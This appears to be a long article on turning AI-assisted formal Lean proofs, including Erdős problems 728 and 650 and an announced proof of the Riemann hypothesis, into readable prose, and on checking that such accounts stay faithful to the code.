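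The table pairs lemmas but doesn't show that their proofs agree, and it covers only the simplified file. Simplifying the file may have changed the proof's approach, and Sothanaphan doesn't compare the paper with Aristotle's first proof or GPT-5.2 Pro's informal argument.

ChatGPT wrote a large fraction of the paper's words. Sothanaphan extracted a readable proof from the Lean file in conversation with ChatGPT, went through many drafts, and then substantially rewrote various passages. Sothanaphan also checked everything by hand, to the standard of a paper ready for journal submission. Checking by hand is feasible for 14 pages, but nobody could do it for something as long as the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

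The prose made the argument easier to adapt. Tao had observed in the forum that the argument allows a much larger excess, up to exp(c√(log n)) for some small c, and the paper identifies the single estimate that sets this limit. In an appendix, Sothanaphan extracts a more general theorem that also solves two related Erdős problems, which AI systems had solved on 10 and 11 January. Another appendix, drafted by ChatGPT, improves the constants by also counting digits that carry only when a carry arrives from the right. In base 3, for example, doubling the digit 1 produces a carry only in this case. Including these digits raises the expected share of digits counted as carrying from as little as a third to about half.

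### A condition that went missing

Sothanaphan posted the paper on 12 January and revised it on 13 and 15 January. The first version stated the theorem without the condition εn ≤ a, b ≤ (1 − ε)n. Without that condition the theorem is true but trivial, because for large n one can choose a whole number k between c₁ log n and c₂ log n, then set a = n and b = k. Solutions of this kind had made the original problem unsatisfactory. The third version restores the condition in both the abstract and the theorem, presumably for this reason.

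The formal statement of the problem did not have this fault. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, from the public collection Formal Conjectures, requires both a and b to be larger than εn. It sets no upper limits on a and b, but they very nearly follow. If b is larger than εn and a + b exceeds n only by a multiple of log n, then a can't be much larger than (1 − ε)n. The final theorem in the Lean file is named `erdos_728_fc`, apparently after this collection.

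The proof in the paper was also correct. It chooses b = n/2 and a = n/2 + k, which easily satisfies the missing condition for large n. Checking the proof line by line would not have revealed the omission, because every line was correct and the theorem as written followed. To notice it, a reader had to compare the theorem with the formal statement or know what the problem was supposed to exclude. The pairing proof in the sum formula example replaced the original argument, whereas the first version of this paper kept the argument but omitted a condition from the theorem.

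The correction also left parts of the paper out of date. The introduction to the third version still says that the theorem "only records the size of k", which was accurate only before the change. The last section of the proof verifies the bounds on k but never mentions the restored condition. The missing step is very easy, but Lean would have required it. If someone adds a condition to a Lean theorem, the old proof fails until it also establishes that condition, whereas a word processor does not check the proof at all.

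The introduction also wrongly presents the requirement that every prime have enough carries as a restatement of the divisibility, when it is a stronger condition. For m = 2 and k = 2, both C(m + k, k) and C(2m, m) equal 6, so the first divides the second. But the requirement fails, because m + 2 = 4 needs two carries in base 2 and doubling m produces only one. The main text correctly treats the carries as sufficient. The title page is also dated January 2025, a year before the events.

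These mistakes are minor, and papers written without AI have them too. In *Remarks on the Middle Binomial Coefficient*, which works out the extension, Pomerance thanks Sothanaphan and Tao, among others, for comments and for pointing out errors. The missing condition is more serious than the rest because it changed what the paper claimed to prove, and a reader who trusted the Lean check could easily have overlooked it. Printing the formal statement next to the theorem would be an easy precaution.

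### Many versions of one proof

Tao found the solution less interesting than the ability to quickly write and rewrite accounts of the proof. Even one readable paper normally takes a lot of time to write, so authors tend to revise locally, for example by replacing the proof of one lemma. They avoid reorganizing the whole text because that is laborious and may introduce new errors. With a language model, people can produce versions for different readers and at different levels of detail, even if they did not find the argument themselves. Tao would still prefer people to write the essential parts of the official paper, but could imagine many looser, AI-generated versions alongside it.

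Tao's proposal also relies on proof assistants to verify the new texts. This would work if someone translated each version, including the theorem statement, back into Lean. The history of Sothanaphan's theorem suggests that this matters even for small revisions. Easy rewriting could have helped, since a model can search the whole paper for passages that a new condition affects, but it could equally have copied the trivial theorem into every new version.

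### Problem 650: a repair nobody had noticed

People wrote all the published proofs in van Doorn, Li and Tang (2026), *Optimal Bounds for an Erdős Problem on Matching Integers to Distinct Multiples*, although the strategy came from ChatGPT and the Lean proof from Aristotle. The paper determines how many of m positive integers can always be paired with different multiples of themselves in any open interval of length 2L, where L is the largest of the integers. The number is 2√m rounded up, or m if that is smaller.

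To show that one can always pair this many, the proof cuts the interval in half. Each integer a usually has a last multiple in the left half and its next multiple in the right half. These two multiples differ by a, so no two integers give the same pair. If a group of integers has r multiples on the left and s on the right, there are at most r·s such pairs, so the group has at most r·s members. A group of g integers therefore has at least 2√g multiples in the interval, and a standard theorem about matchings then gives the required pairing.

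When the interval starts at a multiple of L, the only multiple of L inside it is the midpoint, so the proof reserves the midpoint for L. Any other integer that divides the midpoint then needs a new pair. Choosing its nearest multiple on either side of the midpoint can fail. For example, with the integers 1, 2 and 5 and the interval from 0 to 10, the midpoint 5 goes to the integer 5, and the integer 2 has the pair 4 and 6. The nearest multiples of 1 on either side of 5 are also 4 and 6, so the integers 1 and 2 share a pair and the count fails.

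ChatGPT's draft used a rule for this case that could give two integers the same pair. Van Doorn and colleagues noticed this only after Aristotle had finished the Lean proof, and they were confused because Lean had accepted the proof. They had to translate it back into ordinary mathematics to find out that Aristotle had replaced the rule with one that works. For an integer a that divides the midpoint, the new rule uses the multiples at distance 2a from the midpoint if 2a is less than L and does not divide the midpoint. Otherwise, it uses those at distance a. In the example, the integer 1 now gets 3 and 7.

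This resembles the trial in which a chatbot silently corrected a faulty factorization while writing a proof in Lean, except that the researchers in that trial had planted the error. The people using the system for problem 728 believed that ChatGPT's draft and the Lean proof agreed until they reread the draft. If they had published the draft alongside the Lean file, the paper would have contained an invalid proof of a correct theorem.

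The published proof uses Aristotle's rule. Van Doorn and colleagues report that their rewriting cut the length of the original proofs by about half. The Lean file has 1,116 lines and 42 lemmas. People can therefore write every sentence of a paper and still preserve a machine's construction, just as ChatGPT can draft much of a paper that follows a Lean file closely. The paper also puts a tick beside each statement proved in Lean.

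## The Riemann hypothesis: from 17 million lines of Lean to 76,000

The Lean files for the two Erdős problems were short enough for people to work through. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note announcing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, along with a Lean proof that is far too long for that. The Lean proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). This is probably more Lean than people have ever written by hand, according to Understanding AI. Only one of the files contains any comments, according to *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

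The theorem itself is short. The zeta function gives a complex number for every complex number s other than 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the Riemann hypothesis states that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Number theorists care about this because the zeros determine how closely the number of primes up to a given size follows the expected pattern. Mathlib already contained the statement, given here in slightly simplified notation:

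```lean
∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
  (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) →
  s ≠ 1 →
  s.re = 1 / 2
```

The second line excludes the zeros at the negative even numbers. The third excludes s = 1, where the zeta function is undefined in ordinary mathematics but Lean has to assign it a value.

The five main theorems of Alpöge's proof cover the Riemann hypothesis and the same claim for Dirichlet L-functions. These relatives of the zeta function help to count, for example, the primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. The theorems don't cover the wider families of L-functions for which mathematicians expect the same claim to hold, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes.

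Alpöge began working intensively on the problem with Claude on 6 October and had the decisive combination of methods on 15 November. According to HeadTopics' summary of Alpöge's account, Alpöge set the direction and Claude was far ahead by the end. The argument derives from one that Sergei Stepanov devised for a simpler analogue of the hypothesis, but it also uses methods that Alpöge had not mastered, so Alpöge, who announced the proof, could not explain all of it.

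### A joke about 250,000 pages

Alpöge published no paper, explaining in the note that a document with all the details would be routine to produce but that nobody could read it, and that posting such "slop" would be inappropriate. Alpöge added that the machine-written text had reached more than 250,000 pages. Its first theorem supposedly began with the observation that, because the real numbers are ordered, a number other than 1/2 is either larger or smaller than 1/2.

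Many news outlets reported the page count as fact. On 23 November, Alpöge wrote on X that it had been a joke and that the theorem's pedantic opening was meant to give this away. According to a quote in Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, Alpöge released only Lean to avoid attaching a slop write-up to this problem, and didn't expect to produce a readable one.

People understandably missed the joke. At 50 lines to the page, the Lean code would fill almost 350,000 pages, so 250,000 pages of prose would have been somewhat shorter than the code. The remark about 1/2 is also typical of literal translation, much like the line in Herald proving that 1 is less than 2.

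In the same post, Alpöge wrote, "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles." IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家澄清 Claude 证明黎曼猜想争议* reports that Alpöge accepted the criticism and said the code should have been cleaned up first, but that this had been harder than expected for technical reasons. Alpöge also guessed that most of the material was unnecessary.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects several mathematicians' objections to the release itself. Andrew Granville called it "garbled" and thought Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible account before announcing anything. Brian Conrad found it outrageous to publish a proof without fully understanding it. Maksym Radziwiłł, whom Alpöge thanks in the note, said that mathematics is about why something is true, which this proof doesn't explain. Radziwiłł is right about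 the Lean code as it stood. But a hurried paper might have been worse than none, because nobody could have checked it against 17 million uncommented lines to see whether it described the same proof.

### How the proof was confirmed

The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the proof within a day. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints their joint statement, which gives four grounds for confidence. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's formulation of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the files and obtained the same exported proof. Two comparison programs had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files exactly matched Mathlib's formulation, copied into a separate file that doesn't depend on Alpöge's. This guards against a library that redefines a term and then proves something easier. Several proof checkers had also accepted the exported proof.

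These checkers are written in different programming languages, and Hindustan Times explains that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, as long as ordinary set theory is sound.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran many of the checks and published a log of them. The checker nanoda took about 28 minutes and con-leche just over three, whereas compiling the files took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine. The checkers do much less work because the export contains finished proof terms, so they don't have to run the tactics that built them. By 22 November, two tools had matched all five main theorems to their intended statements, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). Sutherland also found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which means nobody had added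 an unproved claim as an extra assumption.

### Why deleting unused code saved so little

People in the Lean community set up a project called rh-trim to check, map and shrink the proof. IT之家 reports that the project found the final argument makes up only 6.6% of the whole. The rest builds the tools this argument needs, including much established mathematics that was missing from Mathlib.

When rh-trim removed everything that the main theorems don't depend on, the proof shrank by at most about 8%, and the reduced version never compiled. The figure above therefore doesn't mean that 93.4% of the proof is superfluous.

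The small saving doesn't contradict Alpöge's remark about garbage, because a proof can use code that it doesn't need. Suppose three files contain the following:

```lean
-- File 1
def d (x : ℕ) := x + x
theorem d_even (x : ℕ) : Even (d x) := ⟨x, rfl⟩

-- File 2
def t (x : ℕ) := 2 * x
theorem t_even (x : ℕ) : Even (t x) := even_two_mul x

-- File 3
theorem total_even (a b : ℕ) : Even (a + a + 2 * b) :=
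  (d_even a).add (t_even b)
```

The first file defines d(x) as x + x and proves that it is always even. The second does the same for t(x), defined as 2x. The third proves that a + a + 2b is even by writing it as the sum of two even numbers, d(a) and t(b). The theorem depends on every line, so a program that deletes unused code would remove nothing. Yet d and t are the same function under two names, and anyone who sees the formula written out will notice that it equals 2(a + b).

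AXLE's clean-up tool has the same limitation. A proof spread over 175,187 files has a lot of room for such duplication, and a person or language model looking at one file at a time is unlikely to find it.

### Two new editions

On 25 November, the Anthropic researcher Luke Sernau and several colleagues published two much shorter versions, made with Claude, in a repository called grh-lean. One is for readers and has extensive documentation and a navigation guide. The other keeps the code as short as possible. The table compares their sizes, as reported by IT之家, with that of the original.

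| Edition | Files | Lines of code | All lines, with comments and blank lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 175,187 | – | 17.4 million |
| Readable | 801 | about 300,000 | 477,000 |
| Compact | 792 | about 76,000 | 113,000 |

The size of the reduction depends on which lines are counted. IT之家's figure of 99.56% seems to compare the lines of code in the compact edition with all the lines in the original. Counting all lines in both, the reduction is 99.35%, which makes the compact edition about 154 times shorter. Sernau's own comparison starts from about 15 million lines, perhaps because it leaves out blank lines in both versions, and this makes the factor nearly 200. All of these reductions are far larger than rh-trim's 8%.

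The new editions are also much easier to work with. An ordinary computer with 12 processor cores and 24 gigabytes of memory can build the compact one in an hour or two if it already has a compiled copy of Mathlib. Anyone may change and redistribute the new editions, whereas Alpöge had released the original without a licence. The new editions contain no `sorry` and use the same three axioms as the original. Sernau's team ran Lean's kernel and several independent checkers on them. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished a separate check of the compact edition on 26 November, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), and Sutherland's checks also succeeded.

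IT之家 suggests that a prose version of the compact edition would take under 1,300 pages. It applies the original's ratio of lines to pages to the 76,000 lines, but that ratio relies on the figure of 250,000 pages, which Alpöge made up. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, made a more useful estimate. In HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, he expects that mathematicians working together could get a readable version below 10,000 pages and perhaps below 1,000. The wide range reflects how little anyone knew about the proof at the time.

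The readable edition is probably the better source for writing such a version, although it has about four times as much code. The compact code may leave more of the argument to powerful tactics, as ProofOptimizer's Putnam proof did, and the missing steps could be much harder to fill in for a proof this deep.

The compact edition may not be the shortest possible either. A developer called jychang commented that they had completed about 70% of their own version, at 35,000 lines, when Anthropic published. They had used a single agent running GPT-6.2 Sol, an OpenAI model, on a $100 ChatGPT plan. At the same rate, the full version would have been about 50,000 lines, though the last 30% may have been harder.

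### Flatten, simplify, fold up again

Sernau has described the team's method only briefly, explaining that more detail was not possible. The main technique was to unroll the definitions, which turned the proof into one long, flat argument. Sernau then looked for simplifications in it, including ones that crossed file boundaries, and rolled the result back up into definitions and lemmas.

The example with the three files shows how this helps. Unrolling d(a) and t(b) leaves a + a and 2b, and with both in view the theorem needs one line:

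```lean
theorem total_even (a b : ℕ) : Even (a + a + 2 * b) := ⟨a + b, by ring⟩
```

Here `a + b` is the number to double, and `ring` checks that doubling it gives the right total. Both definitions and both lemmas are now unnecessary. In a longer proof, the last stage would introduce new definitions for whatever still occurs often enough to be worth naming.

The old proof used the fact that a sum of two even numbers is even, while the new one explicitly gives half of the total. In a case this small, one may call these the same argument or different ones, but the change came from simplifying the old proof, not from looking for a new argument. If the same thing happened at thousands of places in the Riemann proof, the changes could add up to a different route through parts of the mathematics without anyone having chosen it.

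Unrolling definitions also makes formulas longer. The effect is minor in the small example, but a serious theorem becomes enormous, and a person could hardly work with the flattened version of even a modest research proof. A language model can work with it much more easily if it can keep rewriting the proof and have Lean check each attempt, which may be why the task took Anthropic's team only a few days.

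In some places, simplification wasn't enough, and the proof needed completely new arguments. Sernau's example is that the new editions leave out the parts of the original that dealt with Vandiver's conjecture, a statement about divisibility in number systems built from roots of 1. The original can't have just assumed this conjecture, because Lean would have listed it among the axioms. It must have proved whatever it needed or avoided the difficult cases.

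### How much of the first argument is left?

Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that the two new editions keep the five main theorems of the original. The comparison programs can confirm this because they compare the theorems' statements. They would give the same result if Sernau's team had replaced Alpöge's argument with another.

Much of the original argument seems to have survived. Sernau's team started from the original proof and simplified it, and Sernau mentions needing new arguments only for some parts. Finding an unrelated proof of the Riemann hypothesis in five days would also have been a much bigger announcement than shortening the existing one.

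However, very little of the original text can have survived. HeadTopics' *Riemann hypothesis* describes a revision that went beyond cleaning up, and IT之家 reports that the team carried over a lot of background material and then thoroughly rewrote it. If rh-trim's 6.6% refers to lines, the final argument alone took up more than 1.1 million lines of the original. The whole compact edition, including all the tools that argument relies on, is less than a tenth as long, so even the core must look completely different.

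Whether it is still the same argument depends on where the changes are. Replacing only the proof of a supporting theorem keeps the main argument, just as Aaron Liu's proof of the sum formula remained a pairing argument no matter how the library's underlying results were proved. The removal of Vandiver's conjecture may be a change of this kind, or it may have altered one of the main steps; Sernau's description is too short to tell. To find out, someone would have to identify the main lemmas of the original and look for each in the new editions.

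The documentation in the readable edition ought to help with this, but it also needs checking. According to the repository's README, as reported by IT之家, Claude wrote all of the Lean code and documentation with direction and advice from people, and no mathematician had read the whole proof. The guide is therefore a language model's informalization of a proof that the same model had just rewritten. Lean ignores comments, so an explanation from an earlier draft would remain after the code beneath it changed. Something similar happened even in Sothanaphan's much shorter paper. The passages that replaced Vandiver's conjecture would be a good place to start checking, because the old explanation can't be right there.

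## The Riemann hypothesis: the accounts in prose

People began explaining the proof before the shorter Lean editions existed. The Zagreb mathematician Siniša Slijepčević told the Croatian news site srednja.hr that about ten prose summaries appeared within 24 hours of Alpöge's announcement. Slijepčević estimates that they covered 15 to 20% of the proof, all of it near the surface. The rest mainly constructs one complicated object, which Slijepčević compares to a very deep hole that had to be dug layer by layer.

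### The surface: a ceiling on a sum over primes

For s larger than 1, the zeta function is the sum of 1/nˢ over all positive whole numbers n. Euler found that it is also a product with one factor for each prime, so its behaviour carries information about the primes. Casey Dunn's *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (2026) explains this with interactive pictures and a text by the model Claude Fable 5.2.

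The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki maps the proof in an online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). It is built around a particular sum over primes and their powers. Let Λ(n) be log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. The sum and its expected value are

```
S(y) = sum of Λ(n)·(y/n − 1) over all n up to y
E(y) = y log y − (1 + γ)y + log 2π
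```

where γ is about 0.577. For y = 10 the sum is 9.11 and the expected value 9.09. If the Riemann hypothesis holds, the difference between them never exceeds about 0.046·√y. At y = 1,000,000 the sum is about 12.2 million, and the hypothesis allows an error of only about 46.

Each nontrivial zero of the zeta function adds a wave to this difference, and the height of the wave grows like y raised to the real part of the zero. Zeros with real part 1/2 give waves that grow like √y. A zero with real part 0.7 would give a much larger wave, growing like y^0.7. The proof rules out such a zero by bounding the difference from above. An upper bound is enough because a wave that swings far down must also swing far up.

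The ceiling in the proof applies to combinations of several such differences, including ones for Dirichlet L-functions. For any small ε, a suitable combination stays below y^(1/2 + 9ε) throughout an interval from Y to Y^(3/2), and such intervals exist for arbitrarily large Y. Waves from different zeros might still cancel where one of them alone would exceed the ceiling. The proof deals with this using the Mellin transform, an integral that sorts a function by the powers of y it contains. A zero to the right of 1/2 would give the transform a pole, a point where it is infinite, and the ceiling rules this out. The weights in the combination are positive, so the contributions of one zero add up. A symmetry of the zeta function pairs every nontrivial zero s with another at 1 − s, so if there are none to the right of 1/2, there are none to the left either.

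Two kernels have separately accepted the step from the ceiling to the Riemann hypothesis, with the ceiling as an explicit assumption. This is helpful evidence for a prose account because it shows that the proof can be divided where the prose divides it.

### Divisibility against size

Proving the ceiling is the hard part. Michael Rubinstein's published analysis explains the basic argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz's summary, a central idea is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with their limited size.

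A classical argument limits the number of primes between n and 2n by bounding their product. For example, the number of ways to choose 10 things from 20 is 20!/(10!·10!) = 184,756. The primes 11, 13, 17 and 19 divide the top of the fraction but not the bottom, so their product, 46,189, must divide 184,756. In the same way, the product of all primes between n and 2n must divide the number of ways to choose n things from 2n. That number is always less than 4ⁿ, so the product is too.

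That bound is far too weak for the Riemann hypothesis. A nonzero number N that each prime divides many times could give a better one. If pᵐ divides N for every prime p in some set, the logarithms of those primes add up to at most (log N)/m. To improve the bound, m must increase without making N grow too fast. Such an argument can only show that there aren't too many primes, which is presumably why the proof gives an upper bound but no lower bound.

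In 1969 Sergei Stepanov used the same conflict for polynomials, where degree takes the place of size. Fix a suitable polynomial f and a large prime p, and ask for how many x from 0 to p − 1 the value f(x) leaves the same remainder as a nonzero square on division by p. One expects about half of them. Stepanov constructed a nonzero polynomial that vanishes to order m at every such x, meaning that its first m − 1 derivatives are zero there too. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, counting each as often as its order. The degree here is at most about mp/2 + C(m² + p), where C depends only on f. Dividing by m gives

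```
number of such x  ≤  p/2 + C·(m + p/m)
```

Increasing m shrinks the last term but enlarges the one before it. The best choice is m ≈ √p, which leaves an error of about 2C·√p. The √p here is the counterpart of the √y in the Riemann hypothesis. The same method limits how often f(x) is not a square, and since the two counts add up to nearly p, neither can be much too small.

Whole numbers have no derivatives, so it isn't obvious what vanishing to order m should mean for them. Alpöge and Claude use a chain of theta lifts instead. A theta function is a series such as 1 + 2q + 2q⁴ + 2q⁹ + ..., whose exponents are the squares, and it has many symmetries. Functions with symmetries of this general kind are called automorphic forms. A theta lift uses a theta function to turn one automorphic form into another with a different group of symmetries. In the proof, each lift corresponds roughly to one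 more order of vanishing, and the chain has about √x lifts when the primes go up to x. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Claude supplied this length. It looks natural in hindsight because it matches the best m in Stepanov's argument.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists a draft that works out the simplest case in full, that of the lemniscate, a curve shaped like a figure eight. The curve is closely related to the number system obtained by adding i, the square root of −1, to the whole numbers. Some primes factor in this system, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), and those that don't, such as 3 and 7, are called inert.

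Inert primes are central to Holtz's six-page note *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026). A sum over inert primes alone involves both the zeta function and an L-function, so a zero of one could mask a zero of the other. Holtz uses the quadratic large sieve to find a variant of the sum in which the zero stays visible.

According to Naskręcki's atlas, proving the ceiling still requires Galois representations and bounds from Iwasawa theory, both parts of modern number theory that take years to learn. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports Terence Tao's impression that the proof uses the full power of arithmetic geometry and of the Langlands programme, a web of conjectures connecting distant areas of mathematics. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann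 proof was spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, more than any of the other four, which included Fermat's Last Theorem. Zador, who is not a mathematician, warns that the sorting relied largely on file names and is only a rough guide.

### Five accounts of one proof

Mathematicians can now choose between several prose accounts, which differ greatly in length and in how much of the deep part they cover.

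| Account | Pages | Lean proof it follows | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubinstein's draft | 265 | Alpöge's original | 13 hypotheses still unproved |
| Naskręcki's text | 1,155 | Alpöge's original | No full independent review by people |
| rh-lean-roadmap | 1,687 | Alpöge's original | No full independent review by people |
| Zagreb article | – | Alpöge's original | Complete, according to Slijepčević |
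| Holtz's note | 6 | Alpöge's original and Sernau's simplification, with Rubinstein's account | Central bound not derived |

Rubinstein posted a 164-page first version the day after the announcement and the 265-page version a day later, both written with Claude, Codex and Gemini. The draft covers only the zeta function. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from an inequality labelled (M), which seems to have the same role as the ceiling, and from two estimates that Rubinstein proves using published theorems. (M) depends on thirteen numbered hypotheses, stated in classical terms, and the draft proves none of them outright. Rubinstein also records which facts come from the Lean development and what remains to be written.

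A reader can accept every line of the draft and still not have a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though I don't think this counts against the draft.

 A model asked for a complete text could have covered the same gaps with plausible paragraphs, and very few readers would have noticed.

According to Root.cz, the two longest accounts link their steps to the original Lean proof, and AI did a significant share of the writing. Naskręcki's atlas divides the proof into 14 components and links each step to a fixed version of the Lean source, so later edits can't change what a link points to. It maps 107 declarations (definitions, lemmas and theorems). By Rubinstein's count, the main theorems depend on 1,484,729 declarations, though most of these must be routine.

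Like Sothanaphan's table of lemmas, such links don't show whether the prose describes the code correctly. Even finding the right code can be uncertain. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of all 175,187 files, shows where each step in Alpöge's timeline of the discovery seems to occur. Following an outline by the GitHub user jae-63, it grades every match as clear, plausible from names and position, or weak. Other accounts would benefit from similar grades. The map also predicts which field of mathematics each file belongs to, but its predictions agree with a language model's reading only about half the time.

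Slijepčević's team went furthest into the deep part, which they call the theta tower. Several dozen AI agents with a shared database worked on it for four days using Aleph, the team's own AI platform for mathematics. Mathematicians wrote several hundred prompts to keep the agents from getting lost in the messy original. Slijepčević considers the resulting clearer logical structure more important than the text.

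The team also recognized results by two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, in key steps where the Lean code didn't name them. This helps specialists know where to start reading, but a writer who recognizes a known theorem is also more likely to substitute it for what the code proves.

According to Slijepčević, a professional mathematician could now read and check the whole proof, but would probably need several years. Nobody can have done so yet. People steered the work and understand its main elements, but the claim that the article is complete and faithful still depends largely on the agents that wrote it.

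Holtz's note is the only one of the five that a mathematician could read in an afternoon. It gives a short route from an arithmetic bound to the Riemann hypothesis, but Holtz states in the abstract that it does not derive the bound, which is the hard part of the proof. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) is therefore too generous in presenting the note as the missing piece that everyone had been waiting for.

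This route differs from the one in Naskręcki's atlas. Holtz uses an average over the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on, whereas the original has a ceiling at every point of long intervals. The change may come from Holtz, from Rubinstein or from Sernau's rewriting of the Lean code. It affects only the surface part and may well be an improvement, but readers who want to know what Alpöge's files contain need to be told about it.

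More versions are likely to follow. *The Riemann Handbook*, by a developer called tamnd, presents another Lean edition as a book. Two prose accounts may therefore disagree about a step because each faithfully follows a different Lean proof.

### From 49 pages to half a page

An earlier AI proof reached readers much more easily. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This weaker statement requires only that the zeros lie at least a fixed distance from the edges of the strip between real parts 0 and 1. Infobae's *¿El mayor logro de la IA en matemática?* (2026) compares the strip to an eight-lane road and the zeros to cars. Riemann thought that all the cars drive along the middle line. OpenAI's model proved that the two outer lanes are empty, so every nontrivial zero has a real part between 1/8 and 7/8. Previously,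 mathematicians knew only of an empty margin that narrows further along the road.

Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying that a human would have won an instant Fields Medal for the work. Maksym Radziwiłł called the papers horribly written and said that any journal would reject them immediately. A few weeks later, he had reportedly condensed the 49-page argument to half a page.

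This was possible partly because the proof came as a paper, however bad, and not only as code. OpenAI had also released a second manuscript with the weaker boundary 11/12. According to kwnorton, in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, people had edited that manuscript for readability. The work also drew on techniques that Radziwiłł had developed with Alexander Dunn, so Radziwiłł was about as well prepared as a reader could be. Half a page is enough for someone who can supply the rest from memory. Most mathematicians would need many more pages, though probably fewer than 49.

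People outside OpenAI understood the argument well enough to rebuild or extend it. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists an independent Lean version of the 11/12 argument, a direct Lean proof by Kontorovich for the zeta function, and two formalized refinements of the 7/8 result. These don't confirm that the half-page version is faithful.

The full Riemann proof will probably be harder to condense. In the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says that the quasi-Riemann proof combines many things people had already toyed with, but that the full proof looked completely different at first glance. A specialist can replace ten pages with a phrase only if other specialists know what it means, and no such phrases exist yet for the theta tower.

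### What the Lean files leave out

For most of history, mathematicians could convince others of a theorem only by giving them reasoning to follow. Hindustan Times points out that Lean separates being convinced of a theorem from following the reasoning. Abhishek Saha, quoted by HeadTopics, likewise distinguishes knowing that a proof exists from understanding it. Saha hopes that understanding this proof will lead to new conjectures and perhaps new fields.

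Some of that may happen without much human understanding. On 29 November, nine days after the announcement, the company Axiom said it had extended the method to the zeta functions of many larger number systems. The Lean version assumes three theorems from the literature, and people still have to check that it states them correctly. If the extension holds up, a proof that nobody had read in full will already have been adapted to new problems.

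Tao thinks machine proofs can be entirely correct and still lack what he calls a "penumbra" of further insight. People acquire this insight by trying approaches that fail, learning why, and seeing which steps matter and which are technicalities. The finished paper reflects some of this insight even when it doesn't mention the failures.

A Lean file contains only the approach that worked, so even a perfect translation could not recover the other approaches. The records of Alpöge's weeks of work with Claude would be a better source, if anyone went through them. Alpöge's timeline is a start, but Alpöge warned that the summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense".

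In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao divided mathematical work into five stages: finding a proof, checking it, explaining it, having the community digest it, and building it into theory and teaching. He thinks AI and Lean speed up the first two but can't do the other three alone.

Explanation seems to be the stage where this could change soonest. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales asks a model for the new ideas and overall picture of an AI-written paper instead of reading it directly, then tries to fill in the details without the model. Tao used a chatbot in a similar way to understand the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Alpöge and Claude found in July. Both are experts who can test an explanation by working with it, which is very different from trusting a thousand pages that a model wrote without being asked a question.

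Models working on their own still write papers that experts dislike. In August, Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine gave up on one of Claude's papers after two hours because he found it too complicated and not human. Papers by humans can be hard to read too. A 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, appeared on the day of Alpöge's announcement and takes a different approach to the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Brian Conrad, who had spent months on it, told The New York Times that it was credible and had no major gaps, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Masullo considered the manuscript unfit for circulation.

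Zador suggests that people feel they understand a theory when it is small enough to run in their heads. By that standard, none of the long accounts can provide understanding, however clear each page is. Eugenia Cheng goes further in a comment quoted in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, comparing the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a feat of engineering but not of mountaineering. That seems fair of the Lean files, but people can also use them to look for a proof that humans could follow.

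Mathematicians agree that the machine's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not the one "from the Book", their expression for a proof so elegant that it shows exactly why a theorem is true. Several partial proofs are much more elegant, but each has a gap. Slijepčević hopes that an idea in the machine's proof will fill one of these gaps. People could understand the resulting proof, but it would be a different proof from the one in Alpöge's files.

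## Euclid's Elements: testing whether two versions give the same argument

To tell whether a prose account gives the same argument as the Lean files, readers need a way to compare arguments. While preparing his 1900 lecture on open problems, David Hilbert considered including a 24th problem, which was to develop a theory for comparing proofs and find criteria for deciding which proof of a theorem is the simplest. He left it out, and the historian Rüdiger Thiele later found it in his notebooks, as Straßburger recounts in *Proof Nets and the Identity of Proofs* (2006).

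A useful test of whether two proofs give the same argument must be stricter than checking that they prove the same theorem, because that check would accept any proof of the theorem as a substitute for any other. It must also allow some differences in symbols, since every translation changes them.

### Removing detours

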